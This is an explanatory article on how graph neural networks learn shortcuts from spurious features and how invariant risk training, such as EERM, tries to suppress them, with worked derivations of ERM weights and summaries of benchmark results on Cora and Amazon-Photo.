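# Shortcut learning from spurious features in graph neural networks, and how invariant risk training tries to suppress it

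## Graph neural networks, environments and spurious features

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as papers that cite one another or web pages that link to one another. It computes a representation of each node, which is a list of numbers, by repeatedly combining the node's features with those of its neighbours, and it predicts a label from that representation. Like other neural networks, a GNN can score well by learning a shortcut, a rule that relies on features that correlate with the label only in the setting where the data come from. Ordinary testing tends to miss shortcuts because they still work on new data from the same setting, but they fail on data from another year, country or institution. Invariant learning is a family of training methods that aim to suppress shortcuts by favouring relations between features and labels that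 stay the same across settings.

### Message passing on a three-node graph

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In the graphs discussed here, each node has features, a row of numbers that describes it. The usual notation is $G = (A, X)$, where the adjacency matrix $A$ records which nodes have an edge between them and $X$ holds the features.

Almost every GNN in use alternates two operations, according to the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026): it gathers information from a node's neighbours, then updates the node's own representation with what it has gathered. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) described at least eight earlier models in these terms and gave the scheme the name message passing. Slightly simplified from the form in Vasileiou, Jegelka and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph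 Neural Networks*, round $t$ of message passing computes

$$h_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{UPD}\big(h_v^{(t-1)},\ \mathrm{AGG}\{h_u^{(t-1)} : u \text{ is a neighbour of } v\}\big),$$

where $h_v^{(0)}$ is the node's original features, AGG is some way of pooling the neighbours, and UPD merges the result with what the node already had.

The simplest version takes a mean. Suppose paper $b$ cites papers $a$ and $c$, which do not cite each other, so that the edges are $a$–$b$ and $b$–$c$. Give each paper one feature, with values $x_a = 3$, $x_b = 0$ and $x_c = 6$. One round of averaging over each node and its neighbours gives

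$$h_a = \tfrac{3+0}{2} = 1.5, \qquad h_b = \tfrac{3+0+6}{3} = 3, \qquad h_c = \tfrac{0+6}{2} = 3.$$

A working GNN also multiplies these averages by weights learned in training and usually passes them through a non-linear function, but information flows in the same way.

A second round gives paper $a$ the value $(1.5 + 3)/2 = 2.25$. This value depends on paper $c$, even though no edge joins $a$ and $c$. If $x_c$ were 0, it would be 1.25. Information travels one step per round, so after $L$ rounds a node's representation depends on everything within $L$ steps of it and nothing beyond, a region called the node's ego-graph. In *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) write $N_v$ for the nodes within $L$ steps of $v$, including $v$ itself, and $G_v = (A_v, X_v)$ for the edges and features inside that region. In this example, the ego-graph of $a$ contains $a$ and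 $b$ for one round and the whole graph for two.

In node-level prediction, such as finding the sub-area of one paper, the model applies a classifier straight to $h_v$. Graph-level prediction asks for one label for a whole graph, such as whether a molecule inhibits the replication of HIV. *How Much Does Message Passing Matter?* (2026) explains that the model must first compress all the node representations into one vector of fixed length. Averaging the three first-round values above, for example, would summarize the graph as 2.5. The two tasks also differ in what counts as a single example, which causes much of the difficulty with shortcuts at node level.

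### Venue, citation index and environment

Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a citation network, where the task is to predict a paper's sub-area from its venue (the journal or conference that published it) and its citation index (a measure of how often it is cited). The venue is related to the sub-area in the same way wherever the data come from. The citation index is also correlated with the sub-area, since some fields cite more than others, but it depends on the environment too. For example, in a network from a later year, the same papers have had longer to collect citations.

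In their mathematical version the sub-area is a number instead of a category, which keeps the algebra short. Write $x_v^1$ for venue, $x_v^2$ for citation index, $y_v$ for the label and $\operatorname{mean}_v$ for the average of a quantity over paper $v$ and its neighbours. Then

$$y_v = \operatorname{mean}_v(x^1) + n_v^1, \qquad x_v^2 = \operatorname{mean}_v(y) + n_v^2 + \epsilon .$$

The ego-graph here extends one hop. The terms $n_v^1$ and $n_v^2$ are independent random noise, and $\epsilon$ is zero-mean noise whose spread depends on the environment. Venues determine the label, and the label helps determine the citation index.

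Suppose the venue scores in the three-paper graph are 3, 0 and 6, and the noise is zero. The labels are then the averages already worked out, 1.5, 3 and 3. Averaging the labels in the same way gives citation indices of 2.25, 2.5 and 3, to which the environment adds $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon = 2$ in one environment, the indices there are 4.25, 4.5 and 5. If $\epsilon = -2$ in another, they are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, although the venues and sub-areas are the same. A model that averaged the venue scores would predict the labels correctly in both environments. A model that had learned in the first environment to predict a label of 3 from an index of 4.5 would go wrong in the second, where the two papers with that label have indices of 0.5 and 1.

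Paper $c$ has a venue score of 6 but a label of 3. The stable information is in the average over the ego-graph, so a GNN has to find the right features and combine them over the right neighbourhood.

An environment is a setting of data collection that can change how features relate to labels, and an environment label records which setting a node or graph came from. A feature is invariant if its relation to the label is the same in every environment. A spurious feature is correlated with the label in the training environments, but this relation changes in others. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), a well-known proposal for using environment labels in training, builds on earlier work on causal prediction and assumes that the training data come from distinct environments. Its example is a picture classifier that links cows with green backgrounds. The link is strong, but its strength varies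 between datasets, so the classifier should discard it.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. Predicting sub-area from citation index is an example on a graph. Some authors use "spurious" more broadly. *SCL-GNN* (Zhang and Dai, 2026) considers a network of researchers in which being a student happens to correlate with working on artificial intelligence. A model that learns this correlation may misclassify an industry researcher even when the test data follow the same distribution as the training data. Comparing environments would not expose that error. Defining spurious features by change across environments therefore covers only part of the harm that coincidental features do, but it gives a training method something to measure.

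What the method measures is the risk, the average loss of a model $f$ in one environment $e$:

$$R(e) = \frac{1}{|V_e|}\sum_{v \in V_e} \ell\big(f(G_v), y_v\big),$$

where $V_e$ is the set of nodes from that environment and $\ell$ scores the gap between prediction and label. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all the training data and ignores which environment each node came from. The aim in out-of-distribution (OOD) work is stricter. Wu and colleagues state it as finding the model with the smallest risk in its worst environment, where the possible environments include ones that never appear in training. No amount of data from the training environments can settle that problem alone, which is why the field adds the assumption that invariant features exist. In practice researchers report OOD accuracy, the accuracy on data from environments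 that the model did not see in training.

### Concept shift and covariate shift

Environments can differ in two ways, because the joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as $P(X, Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X)$ and either factor can change. *GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of 11 graph datasets, has separate tests for each. Under covariate shift, the input distribution changes, $P^{\text{train}}(X) \neq P^{\text{test}}(X)$, while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. Under concept shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes, $P^{\text{train}}(Y \mid X) \neq P^{\text{test}}(Y \mid X)$.

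Concept shift is the kind of shift that makes a shortcut fail. *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an artificial dataset. Each node belongs to one of four classes and has four features, two invariant and two spurious. The table gives the centre of each class, and individual nodes scatter around that centre with variance one.

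| Features and environment | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant pair, all environments | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Spurious pair, training environment 1 | (3, 3) | (−3, 3) | (−3, −3) | (3, −3) |
| Spurious pair, training environment 2 | (−3, 3) | (−3, −3) | (3, −3) | (3, 3) |
| Spurious pair, test environment | (−3, −3) | (3, −3) | (3, 3) | (−3, 3) |

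Within any one environment, the spurious pair predicts a node's class better than the invariant pair, because its neighbouring class centres are 6 apart rather than 2, with the same scatter. But a node near (−3, −3) belongs to class 2 in the first training environment, class 1 in the second and class 0 in the test environment. Each of the other three positions also corresponds at test time to a class that it never had in training.

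In the covariate version of the dataset, the pair of spurious features is centred on (2, 2) in one training environment, (4, 4) in the other and (6, 6) in the test environment, regardless of class. Wang and colleagues still call these features spurious, although they carry no information about the label and using them would not help a model in training. But if a model has given them some weight by accident, its predictions in the test environment can be arbitrary, because the values there are outside the range it has seen.

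Concept shift and covariate shift rarely occur separately in real data. Gui and colleagues point out that correlating a feature with the label also correlates it, through the label, with the invariant features, which changes the input distribution. A concept shift therefore always brings some covariate shift. In the citation example, changing $\epsilon$ alters what a given citation index implies about sub-area and also raises or lowers the indices themselves. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) goes further and argues that the benchmark's shifts can be implemented properly only on synthetic graphs or by appending synthetic features.

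One dataset in the benchmark consists of university web pages, which the model must sort into five classes, with the university as the source of the shift. In the concept-shift version, ERM reached 65.0% accuracy on held-out pages from the training distribution and 27.8% on the shifted pages, compared with 47.9% on a random split of the same dataset. Scoring above the random-split result while a correlation holds, and far below it once the correlation breaks, looks very much like shortcut learning, although the comparison is loose because the splits contain different pages.

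### Invariance and sufficiency

Let $r$ be a representation that a model computes from an ego-graph. Wu and colleagues assume that some representation meets two conditions. The first is invariance:

$$p(y \mid r, e) = p(y \mid r).$$

In words, once $r$ is known, learning which environment the node came from says nothing more about its label. The second is sufficiency:

$$y = c^*(r) + n,$$

where $c^*$ is some function and $n$ is noise independent of everything else. In words, $r$ contains all that is needed to predict the label, up to chance.

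Neither condition is enough alone. In the citation example, a representation that gave every paper the same value would be invariant, because the distribution of sub-areas does not depend on the environment, but it would be useless for prediction. A representation that kept both features would contain everything needed for prediction, but it would not be invariant, because the same venues and citation index indicate different sub-areas under different values of $\epsilon$. The average venue over the ego-graph meets both conditions, with $c^*$ returning its input.

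Wu and colleagues also restate the pair in terms of mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Invariance becomes $I(y; e \mid r) = 0$, and sufficiency becomes maximizing $I(y; r)$. Their proof drops the noise term, which matters for the second restatement. With noise present, a paper's citation index reveals something about its label that the venues do not, because the index depends on the label, including its noise. Adding this spurious feature to the representation would then raise $I(y; r)$, so maximizing $I(y; r)$ makes sense only among representations that already satisfy invariance. Training methods try to impose that restriction by adding penalties to the loss.

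### Dependent nodes and missing environment labels

Standard learning theory assumes that training examples are independent draws from one distribution. This assumption holds fairly well for whole graphs, such as separate molecules, but not for nodes in one graph. In the three-paper graph, $b$ belongs to the ego-graph of every paper, so changing its venue alters all three inputs, which may in turn change all three labels.

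This complicates even basic definitions. Vasileiou and colleagues explain that the average loss over the training nodes is easy to write down, but defining the expected loss it should estimate requires deciding what the distribution is over. One framework samples a graph, a node and a label together, while another fixes the graph and samples only nodes with their labels. Wu and colleagues take a middle course by treating the data as generated in two steps, first the whole graph and then each node's label given its ego-graph. They assume that the label depends on the rest of the network only through the ego-graph, which lets them treat a graph as a collection of pairs $(G_v, y_v)$. The pairs still overlap, and *Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) lists this dependence among the reasons its own graph-level method does not carry over directly to nodes.

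Node-level data also tend to lack environment labels. Wu and colleagues observe that the training data for such tasks are often a single graph, with no record of which environment each node belongs to. When there are several graphs and each can be treated as one environment, there may be fewer than five. *Evolving Graph Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) likewise assumes that real-world graph data lack environment labels, and notes that methods therefore usually treat environments as hidden factors. In *CGRL*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) add that dividing the nodes into environments anyway may introduce artificial shifts.

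Many graphs carry a date or place of origin that could supply environment labels, but it is harder to know which record to use. Gui and colleagues built covariate shifts from two different records in a citation network of computer-science papers. When they split the papers by year of publication, ERM's accuracy fell from 72.7% in the training environments to 71.1% outside them. When they split the papers by node degree, the number of citation links a paper has, it fell from 77.5% to 58.9%. Someone who had only the publication years would have had environment labels but seen little sign of the larger problem.

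## Why ordinary training relies on a spurious feature

Empirical risk minimisation can put weight on a spurious feature even with unlimited data and an optimiser that finds the best solution. Wu and colleagues prove this for a simplified form of the citation example, in which venue is the invariant feature and citation index is the spurious one. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and gives the exact weights, which show how strongly the model relies on the citation index and what increases that reliance.

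### The weights that minimise average loss

Let $a$ be the average venue score over a paper and its neighbours. The label is this average plus noise, and the spurious feature $z$ is the label plus more noise and an environment term:

$$y = a + n_1, \qquad z = y + n_2 + \epsilon = a + n_1 + n_2 + \epsilon .$$

The noise terms $n_1$ and $n_2$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The environment term $\epsilon$ has mean 0 and variance $s^2$ across the training environments. The model predicts $\hat y = \theta_1 a + \theta_2 z$, and the weights that ignore the spurious feature are $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0$.

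Subtracting the label from the prediction gives

$$\hat y - y = (\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 1)\,a - (1 - \theta_2)\,n_1 + \theta_2 n_2 + \theta_2 \epsilon .$$

The noise terms are independent of $a$ and of one another, so the cross terms average to zero and the expected squared error is

$$(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 1)^2\,\overline{a^2} + (1-\theta_2)^2 + \theta_2^2 + \theta_2^2 s^2 ,$$

where $\overline{a^2}$ is the average of $a^2$ over the papers. The first term vanishes when the two weights sum to 1. What remains is $1 - 2\theta_2 + (2 + s^2)\theta_2^2$, and setting its derivative to zero gives the ERM solution:

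$$\theta_1 = \frac{1+s^2}{2+s^2}, \qquad \theta_2 = \frac{1}{2+s^2}.$$

The weight on the citation index is positive for every finite $s^2$, because the index contains the label noise $n_1$ and the venue scores do not.

Suppose a paper has an average venue score of 3, with $n_1 = 1$ and the other terms zero. Its label and index are both 4. The invariant rule predicts 3, an error of 1. With $s^2 = 1$, the ERM weights are 2/3 and 1/3, so ERM predicts 3.33, an error of only 0.67.

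The proof simplifies the graph in two ways. Each label is an average of venue scores, and a citation index averages those labels, so the index averages venue scores twice. The proof treats them as averaged once. It also omits the network's further average over neighbouring papers' indices. The algebra is exact for a version of the example without a graph, which Wang and colleagues write down separately.

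Keeping all the averages changes how much the model relies on the index. For example, in a group of $N$ papers that all link to one another and share the same $\epsilon$, the best weight on the index is $1/(2 + Ns^2)$. With three papers and $s^2 = 1$, the weight is still not zero, but it is 1/5 instead of 1/3 because each index now mixes a paper's own noise with that of its neighbours.

### Steadier environments make the reliance stronger

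With $s^2 = 1$, the ERM rule has an expected training error of 2/3, compared with 1 for the invariant rule, all of it from $n_1$. Anyone comparing the two on held-out papers from the training environments would choose the ERM rule, and having more papers from those environments would only make them more confident in that choice.

Now suppose a new environment has $\epsilon = 5$. The invariant rule's error stays at 1. The ERM rule's error becomes

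$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 \times 25 = \tfrac{10}{3}.$$

In training, the error of the rule that uses the spurious feature was a third lower than the invariant rule's, but now it is more than three times as high. The table repeats the calculation for other values of $s^2$. The invariant rule's error is 1 for every value.

| Variance of the environment term, $s^2$ | Weight on venue | Weight on citation index | ERM error in training | ERM error at $\epsilon = 5$ | ERM beats the invariant rule when $\epsilon$ is between |
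|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 6.75 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 3.33 | −2 and 2 |
| 8 | 9/10 | 1/10 | 0.90 | 1.07 | −4.24 and 4.24 |

The model gives the index more weight when the training environments vary less. In the first row they do not vary at all, and the model weights the two features equally. That row has the lowest training error and the highest error in the new environment. In the last row the index is so erratic in training that ERM nearly ignores it, so the same shift adds little error. A model trained on papers from several nearly identical years would therefore look very accurate but be unusually sensitive to such a shift.

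The last column shows that the ERM rule remains better than the invariant rule for shifts of up to $\sqrt{2 + 2s^2}$ in either direction, which is always more than a typical shift in the training data. The invariant rule is preferable only if we expect larger shifts or care more about the worst environment than the average one. Minimising average loss does not account for either concern, so Wu and colleagues use an objective that also penalises the variance of the risk across environments.

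### What message passing can add

The linear example hardly uses the graph, and the same thing could happen in an ordinary regression. Message passing can add to the problem by averaging a feature over a neighbourhood, which may make the feature's correlation with the label useful even when it is too weak to matter for a single node.

As an illustration, take two equally common classes and a yes-or-no feature that agrees with a node's label 60% of the time. A model that looked only at the node's own feature would be right 60% of the time. Now give the node nine neighbours of the same class, whose features agree or disagree independently, and let the model follow the majority of the nine. The chance that at least five of them agree with the label is

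$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{9-k} \approx 0.73 .$$

If the agreement falls from 60% to 40% in a new environment, the majority is right only 27% of the time, so a 20-point drop in agreement lowers accuracy by about 47 points. With 25 neighbours, accuracy would fall from about 85% to about 15%.

The numbers depend on two generous assumptions. One is that all the neighbours belong to the node's class. Homophily is the usual measure of this, and *Limits of message passing for node classification* (2025) defines edge homophily as the fraction of edges that join nodes of the same class. If each neighbour has only an 80% chance of sharing the node's class, its feature agrees with the node's label 56% of the time, and the majority of nine neighbours is right about 64% of the time. If the chance is 50%, the neighbours' features carry no information about the label. *Uplifting Message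 Passing Neural Network with Graph Original Information* (2022) proves that in some range of homophily, averaging leads to more classification errors than using the raw features.

The other assumption is that the neighbours' features are independent of one another. If the features of all nine neighbours always moved together, they would give no more information than one neighbour, and the majority would be right 60% of the time.

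Averaging strengthens invariant and spurious features in the same way, so even a weak correlation of either kind can become worth using.

Fairness research offers some evidence that this happens in real graphs. It is concerned with sensitive attributes, such as a person's region or gender, that a model should not use. *BeMap* (2023) compared two networks on Pokec-z, a social network dataset in which people tend to share the sensitive attribute with most of their neighbours. One was a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard GNN that takes weighted averages over neighbours, and the other was the same network without message passing. Neither had the sensitive attribute as an input. The comparison showed that message passing gathers information about the attribute from the neighbourhood, making the attribute easier for a simple classifier to recover.

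*FMP* (2022) explains the same effect theoretically. Averaging reduces the spread of representations within each group, and when enough edges join people with the same attribute, this outweighs any narrowing of the gap between groups. The effect is stronger in denser graphs because each node averages over more neighbours, just as it was stronger with 25 neighbours than with nine in the illustration. These results support the pooling mechanism but not the full explanation, because a sensitive attribute's relation to the label need not change as a spurious feature's does.

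### Extra information and ease of learning

In the linear example, the model relies on the spurious feature because that feature carries extra information about the label in the training environments. The reliance doesn't depend on the training method, since any method that reaches the minimum of the average loss arrives at the same weights.

This cause disappears when there is no label noise. If $n_1 = 0$, venue determines the label exactly and the expected error becomes $(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 1)^2\,\overline{a^2} + \theta_2^2(1 + s^2)$. This is smallest at $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0$, so ERM would ignore the citation index. If a network still relied on a spurious feature in data like these, the reason would have to be something other than label noise.

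The usual explanation is that gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains neural networks, favours features that are easy to learn, a tendency called simplicity bias. In an influential demonstration with images, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) joined a handwritten digit to a more complex photograph, with both halves indicating the same class. The trained networks used only the digit, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

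The remedy depends on the cause. If the spurious feature carries extra information, the training objective has to change, because a better optimiser will not help. If the feature is only easier to learn, then longer training, a different optimiser or more examples that break the correlation might be enough.

### Evidence for ease of learning on graphs

The most direct evidence on graphs comes from Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing Graph Neural Networks via Learning Disentangled Causal Substructure*. They turned pictures of handwritten digits into graphs of at most 75 nodes. Each node is a small patch of the picture, with its position and average colour as features. The task is to name the digit, and in training each digit mostly appears on a background of its own colour. At a bias of 0.9, for example, 90% of the zeros have a red background and the rest have a random one.

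The digit determines the label, so a model that can recognise the digit doesn't need the colour. The table shows accuracy on test graphs whose colours are unrelated to the digits, where guessing would score 10%. GIN and GCNII are two other common GNNs. The last row shows a GCN that Fan and colleagues trained with their method for separating the digit from the background.

| Model | Bias 0.8 | Bias 0.9 | Bias 0.95 |
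|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 50.4% | 29.0% | 13.5% |
| GIN | 57.8% | 36.8% | 16.0% |
| GCNII | 69.7% | 57.7% | 41.0% |
| GCN with debiasing | 82.6% | 78.1% | 63.5% |

At the highest bias, the ordinary GCN does little better than guessing. On test graphs that keep the colour pattern, the ordinary networks' accuracy roughly equals the bias, as it would for a rule based on colour alone. The last row shows that the training graphs contain enough information to do far better.

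Fan and colleagues attribute this to the background's simpler structure, which lets a network reach a low loss quickly. The results fit that explanation, but final accuracy does not show which feature the network learned first. The experiment also does not fully rule out the possibility that the colour adds information. A GCN that reads digits poorly makes errors that the colour can help to correct, just as the citation index helped with $n_1$, even though the colour would be redundant for a network that read digits perfectly. The better results of GCNII, a deeper network, are consistent with this.

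The pattern also varies across datasets. In a version with pictures of clothing, which Fan and colleagues considered more challenging, the GCN's accuracy fell from 63.6% at the lowest bias to 47.7% at the highest. This was a smaller fall than with digits, but it should have been larger if a harder invariant feature always meant more reliance on colour.

In *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) built random graphs of 50 nodes and attached one of two small patterns to each. The pattern determined the label. They also added a node to every training graph, purple for one label and cyan for the other. On test graphs without these coloured nodes, four types of GNN scored between 50.9% and 60.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

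Here the pattern and the colour are equally informative in training, so extra information cannot explain why the networks learned the colour. But Younesian and colleagues gave the planted colours a feature value of 100 and ordinary colours a value of 1. The experiment therefore shows that GNNs take a very easy shortcut when one is available, but it provides little evidence about subtler ones.

In *DIVE* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the spurious feature is part of the graph's shape. Each graph joins a base, such as a wheel or a ladder, to a small motif that determines the label, but in the training data the base also correlates with the label. *DIVE* trained two models together, each selecting which part of the graph to use, and penalised them for selecting the same part. One model came to select the motif, with an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the motif, where 1 is perfect) above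 0.8. The other selected the base, and its score fell to about 0.1. Without the penalty, the score was about 0.5.

The training data supported both rules, and ordinary training did not settle on the right one. Sun and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, but the experiment does not measure whether the base is easier to learn than the motif.

### What comes only from images and artificial data

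Stronger evidence about the order and speed of learning comes from research outside graphs. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) analysed a two-layer network and tested their account on images in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*. They prove that, early in training, the influence of a spurious feature grows in proportion to its correlation with the label and to the square of its magnitude. Later, if the spurious feature is also much less noisy than the invariant one, it can almost entirely determine the network's output for most examples.

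*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a simple condition for a similar model. If the spurious feature agrees with the label in a share $\alpha$ of the examples, the network initially learns it faster than the invariant feature when

$$\beta_s\,(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c ,$$

where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the spurious and invariant signals. At 90% agreement the spurious signal has to be more than 1.25 times as strong. At 60% it has to be more than five times as strong. If the condition carried over to the neighbourhood majority in the earlier illustration, which agrees with the label 73% of the time, the threshold would drop to about 2.1. That would tie message passing to ease of learning as well as to extra information, but the condition comes from a model without a graph.

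*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that training can favor a spurious feature even when it adds no information to the true ones. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on small random batches of data. The inputs are long strings of +1s and −1s. The label depends only on whether the first two values differ, with no label noise, but the third value agrees with the label in nearly all examples. A two-layer network trained with SGD learns the third value first and exponentially fast. As the strings get longer, the network's accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the third value agrees with the label and to 0% where it does not. This happens even with about as many examples as would be enough to learn the true rule if the third value were uninformative.

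The proof requires the share of disagreeing examples to shrink towards zero as the strings get longer. When that share stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar find preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, observed the same in experiments on similar data. Simpler spurious features and stronger correlations slowed the learning of the true rule, but with unlimited fresh examples the network still learned it perfectly at a correlation strength of 0.99. It also retained the spurious feature. In some of their tasks the network learned both features at once, so the shortcut does not always come first. Slower learning led to worse results when data were limited, as labelled nodes often are.

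How much a network relies on a spurious feature also depends on the optimiser. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) trained networks to tell digits apart in pictures with a coloured patch in the corner, and found that networks trained with Adam, a widely used optimiser, relied more on the digit than those trained with plain SGD. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared SGD with a newer optimiser, Muon, on digits with a spurious pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright. These results complicate the argument of Sun and colleagues, who cite the simplicity bias of SGD but trained their own graph models with Adam.

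### Training preferences specific to graphs

Some studies find training preferences that arise only because of the graph. *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't* (2023) considers whole graphs whose labels depend on node features alone, so the edges are irrelevant. The GNN has one set of weights, $\mathbf{w}_1$, for each node's own features and another, $\mathbf{w}_2$, for the sum of its neighbours' features. If every node has $r$ neighbours and a linear rule can separate the classes, gradient descent converges to $\mathbf{w}_2 = r\,\mathbf{w}_1$ when it fits the data perfectly.

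Ordinary training relies on the edges because they amplify the node features. Summed over the graph, each node's features appear once through $\mathbf{w}_1$ and $r$ times through $\mathbf{w}_2$, so a weight in $\mathbf{w}_2$ has $r$ times the effect. Gradient descent tends towards the smallest weights that separate the classes well, and those rely more on $\mathbf{w}_2$. With three neighbours per node, nine tenths of the output comes through the edges. This is harmless when every node has the same number of neighbours. In a graph with uneven numbers, well-connected nodes would have more influence on the output, although nothing about the label justifies it. The planted colours with a value of 100 would have a similar advantage, because a small weight on them has a large effect.

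*How Graph Neural Networks Learn* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a network is trained to make predictions about single nodes, gradient descent implicitly uses the graph's edges to update what the network has learned. The paper links this to good generalisation and to poorer results on graphs where neighbours tend to have different labels, but it is not about spurious features.

There is little evidence that ease of learning drives shortcuts at node level. Zhang and Dai's results on node classification do not distinguish a feature that is easy to learn from one that adds information. A node-level counterpart to the coloured digits, in which the invariant features fully determine the labels, would help separate the two. Experiments that plant a spurious feature in real graphs such as Cora and Photo address the more practical question of how much a trained model relies on the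 feature, whatever the cause.

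## Testing reliance by removing spurious features at inference

The removal test checks whether a trained model relies on spurious features, which high accuracy in the training environments does not show. Researchers run the model twice on the same nodes, first with all their features and then without the spurious ones. If accuracy drops sharply, the model was probably relying on the spurious features. The test requires knowing which features are spurious, so researchers usually add them to a real graph themselves.

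### Planted features in Cora and Amazon-Photo

Wu and colleagues ran the test on two standard datasets: Cora, a citation network of 2,703 papers, and Amazon-Photo, a network of 7,650 products with edges between those that customers often buy together. They kept the edges $A$ and the original features $X_1$, but made new labels and added spurious features. The procedure has five steps.

1. Pass $X_1$ and $A$ through a GNN with random, untrained weights. Its highest-scoring output at each node becomes the node's label, one of ten classes.
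2. Give a second random GNN the labels and an environment number. Its outputs become the spurious features $X_2$.
3. Place the two blocks side by side, so that each node has the features $[X_1, X_2]$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with different environment numbers to make ten graphs. Use one for training, one for validation and eight for testing.
5. Train a two-layer GCN on all the features of the training graph and keep the version with the highest validation accuracy. Then compare its accuracy on the training graph with and without $X_2$.

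This is a non-linear version of the citation example, where $X_1$ corresponds to venue and $X_2$ to citation index. The comparison uses the training graph because the link between $X_2$ and the labels holds there. On a test graph, $X_2$ may mislead the model, so removing it could raise accuracy.

The ERM-trained GCN lost much more accuracy than a GCN trained with Wu and colleagues' own method, explore-to-extrapolate risk minimisation (EERM), which edits the graph's edges to imitate new environments. This happened on both datasets, and also when the random GNNs that made the data were of another type, either SGC (a GCN without the non-linear steps) or GAT (which computes a separate weight for each neighbour). Wu and colleagues published the drops as charts, so the result ranks the two methods but doesn't measure how much either relies on spurious features.

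The model selection method makes the result a little more convincing. The validation graph has its own environment number, so choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy already favours checkpoints where the GCN depends less on $X_2$. ERM still showed the larger drop despite this advantage.

As with the coloured digits, the spurious features in these datasets may also add information, so the drop is not clear node-level evidence for ease of learning. $X_1$ and the edges determine the labels exactly, but the trained GCN has only 32 hidden units per layer and may not reproduce them perfectly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that $X_2$ contains predictive information that may raise training accuracy.

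### Accuracy that varies between test graphs

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, tested several methods on the same datasets with planted spurious features and reported OOD accuracy for each test graph. On average, ERM scored 68.2% on Cora and 88.6% on Photo, while EERM scored 70.5% and 91.8%. These gaps are only two or three points, although the removal test separated the two methods clearly.

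A model's scores on the individual test graphs can show that it uses $X_2$, even when no features are removed. As Wu and colleagues describe the construction, the ten graphs have the same edges, original features and labels, and differ only in $X_2$. A model that ignored $X_2$ would therefore make identical predictions on all eight test graphs, so if its accuracy varies between them, it must be using $X_2$.

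| Method | Cora, average | Cora, lowest to highest | Photo, average | Photo, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.2% | 65.0–71.3% | 88.6% | 84.4–90.1% |
| EERM | 70.5% | 68.0–72.6% | 91.8% | 90.8–92.7% |
| MMD | 75.8% | 52.4–86.2% | 84.8% | 82.1–86.8% |
| GRM | 81.2% | 74.2–89.2% | 92.7% | 91.3–94.3% |

MMD is a general method meant to give representations the same distribution in every environment, and GRM is the method Wang, Tan and colleagues propose. MMD's accuracy on Cora varies by 34 points, whereas random variation between training runs could account for only a point or two. Its average there is still well above ERM's. GRM has the best average on both datasets, but its accuracy on Cora varies by 15 points, more than twice as much as ERM's. A model can evidently do well on average while still using $X_2$, perhaps because $X_2$ in some test environments resembles $X_2$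 in the training data.

Steady accuracy does not prove that a model ignores $X_2$, because relying on $X_2$ might cause equally many errors in all eight test environments.

### How much of the drop is reliance?

The linear example makes it possible to work out exactly what a removal test measures. With $s^2 = 1$, the ERM rule puts a weight of 2/3 on the average venue score $a$ and 1/3 on the citation index $z$, and its expected squared error in training is 2/3. Suppose that $a$ has a mean of zero and a mean square of 9. Setting the index to zero leaves the prediction $2a/3$, so

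$$\hat y - y = \tfrac{2}{3}a - (a + n_1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}a - n_1,$$

and the expected squared error is $9/9 + 1 = 2$. Removing the index triples the error.

A model trained on venue alone would have a weight of 1 on $a$ and an error of 1, so the information in the index reduced the error by only $1 - 2/3 = 1/3$. The rest of the increase, from 1 to 2, comes from keeping the weight on venue at 2/3, which was right only while the index supplied the remainder of the prediction.

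That second part depends on the scale of the venue scores. If the mean square of $a$ were 36 instead of 9, the same removal would raise the error to 5, even though the ERM weights would be the same. The size of a drop in performance is therefore a poor measure of how heavily a model relies on a feature, especially when comparing datasets.

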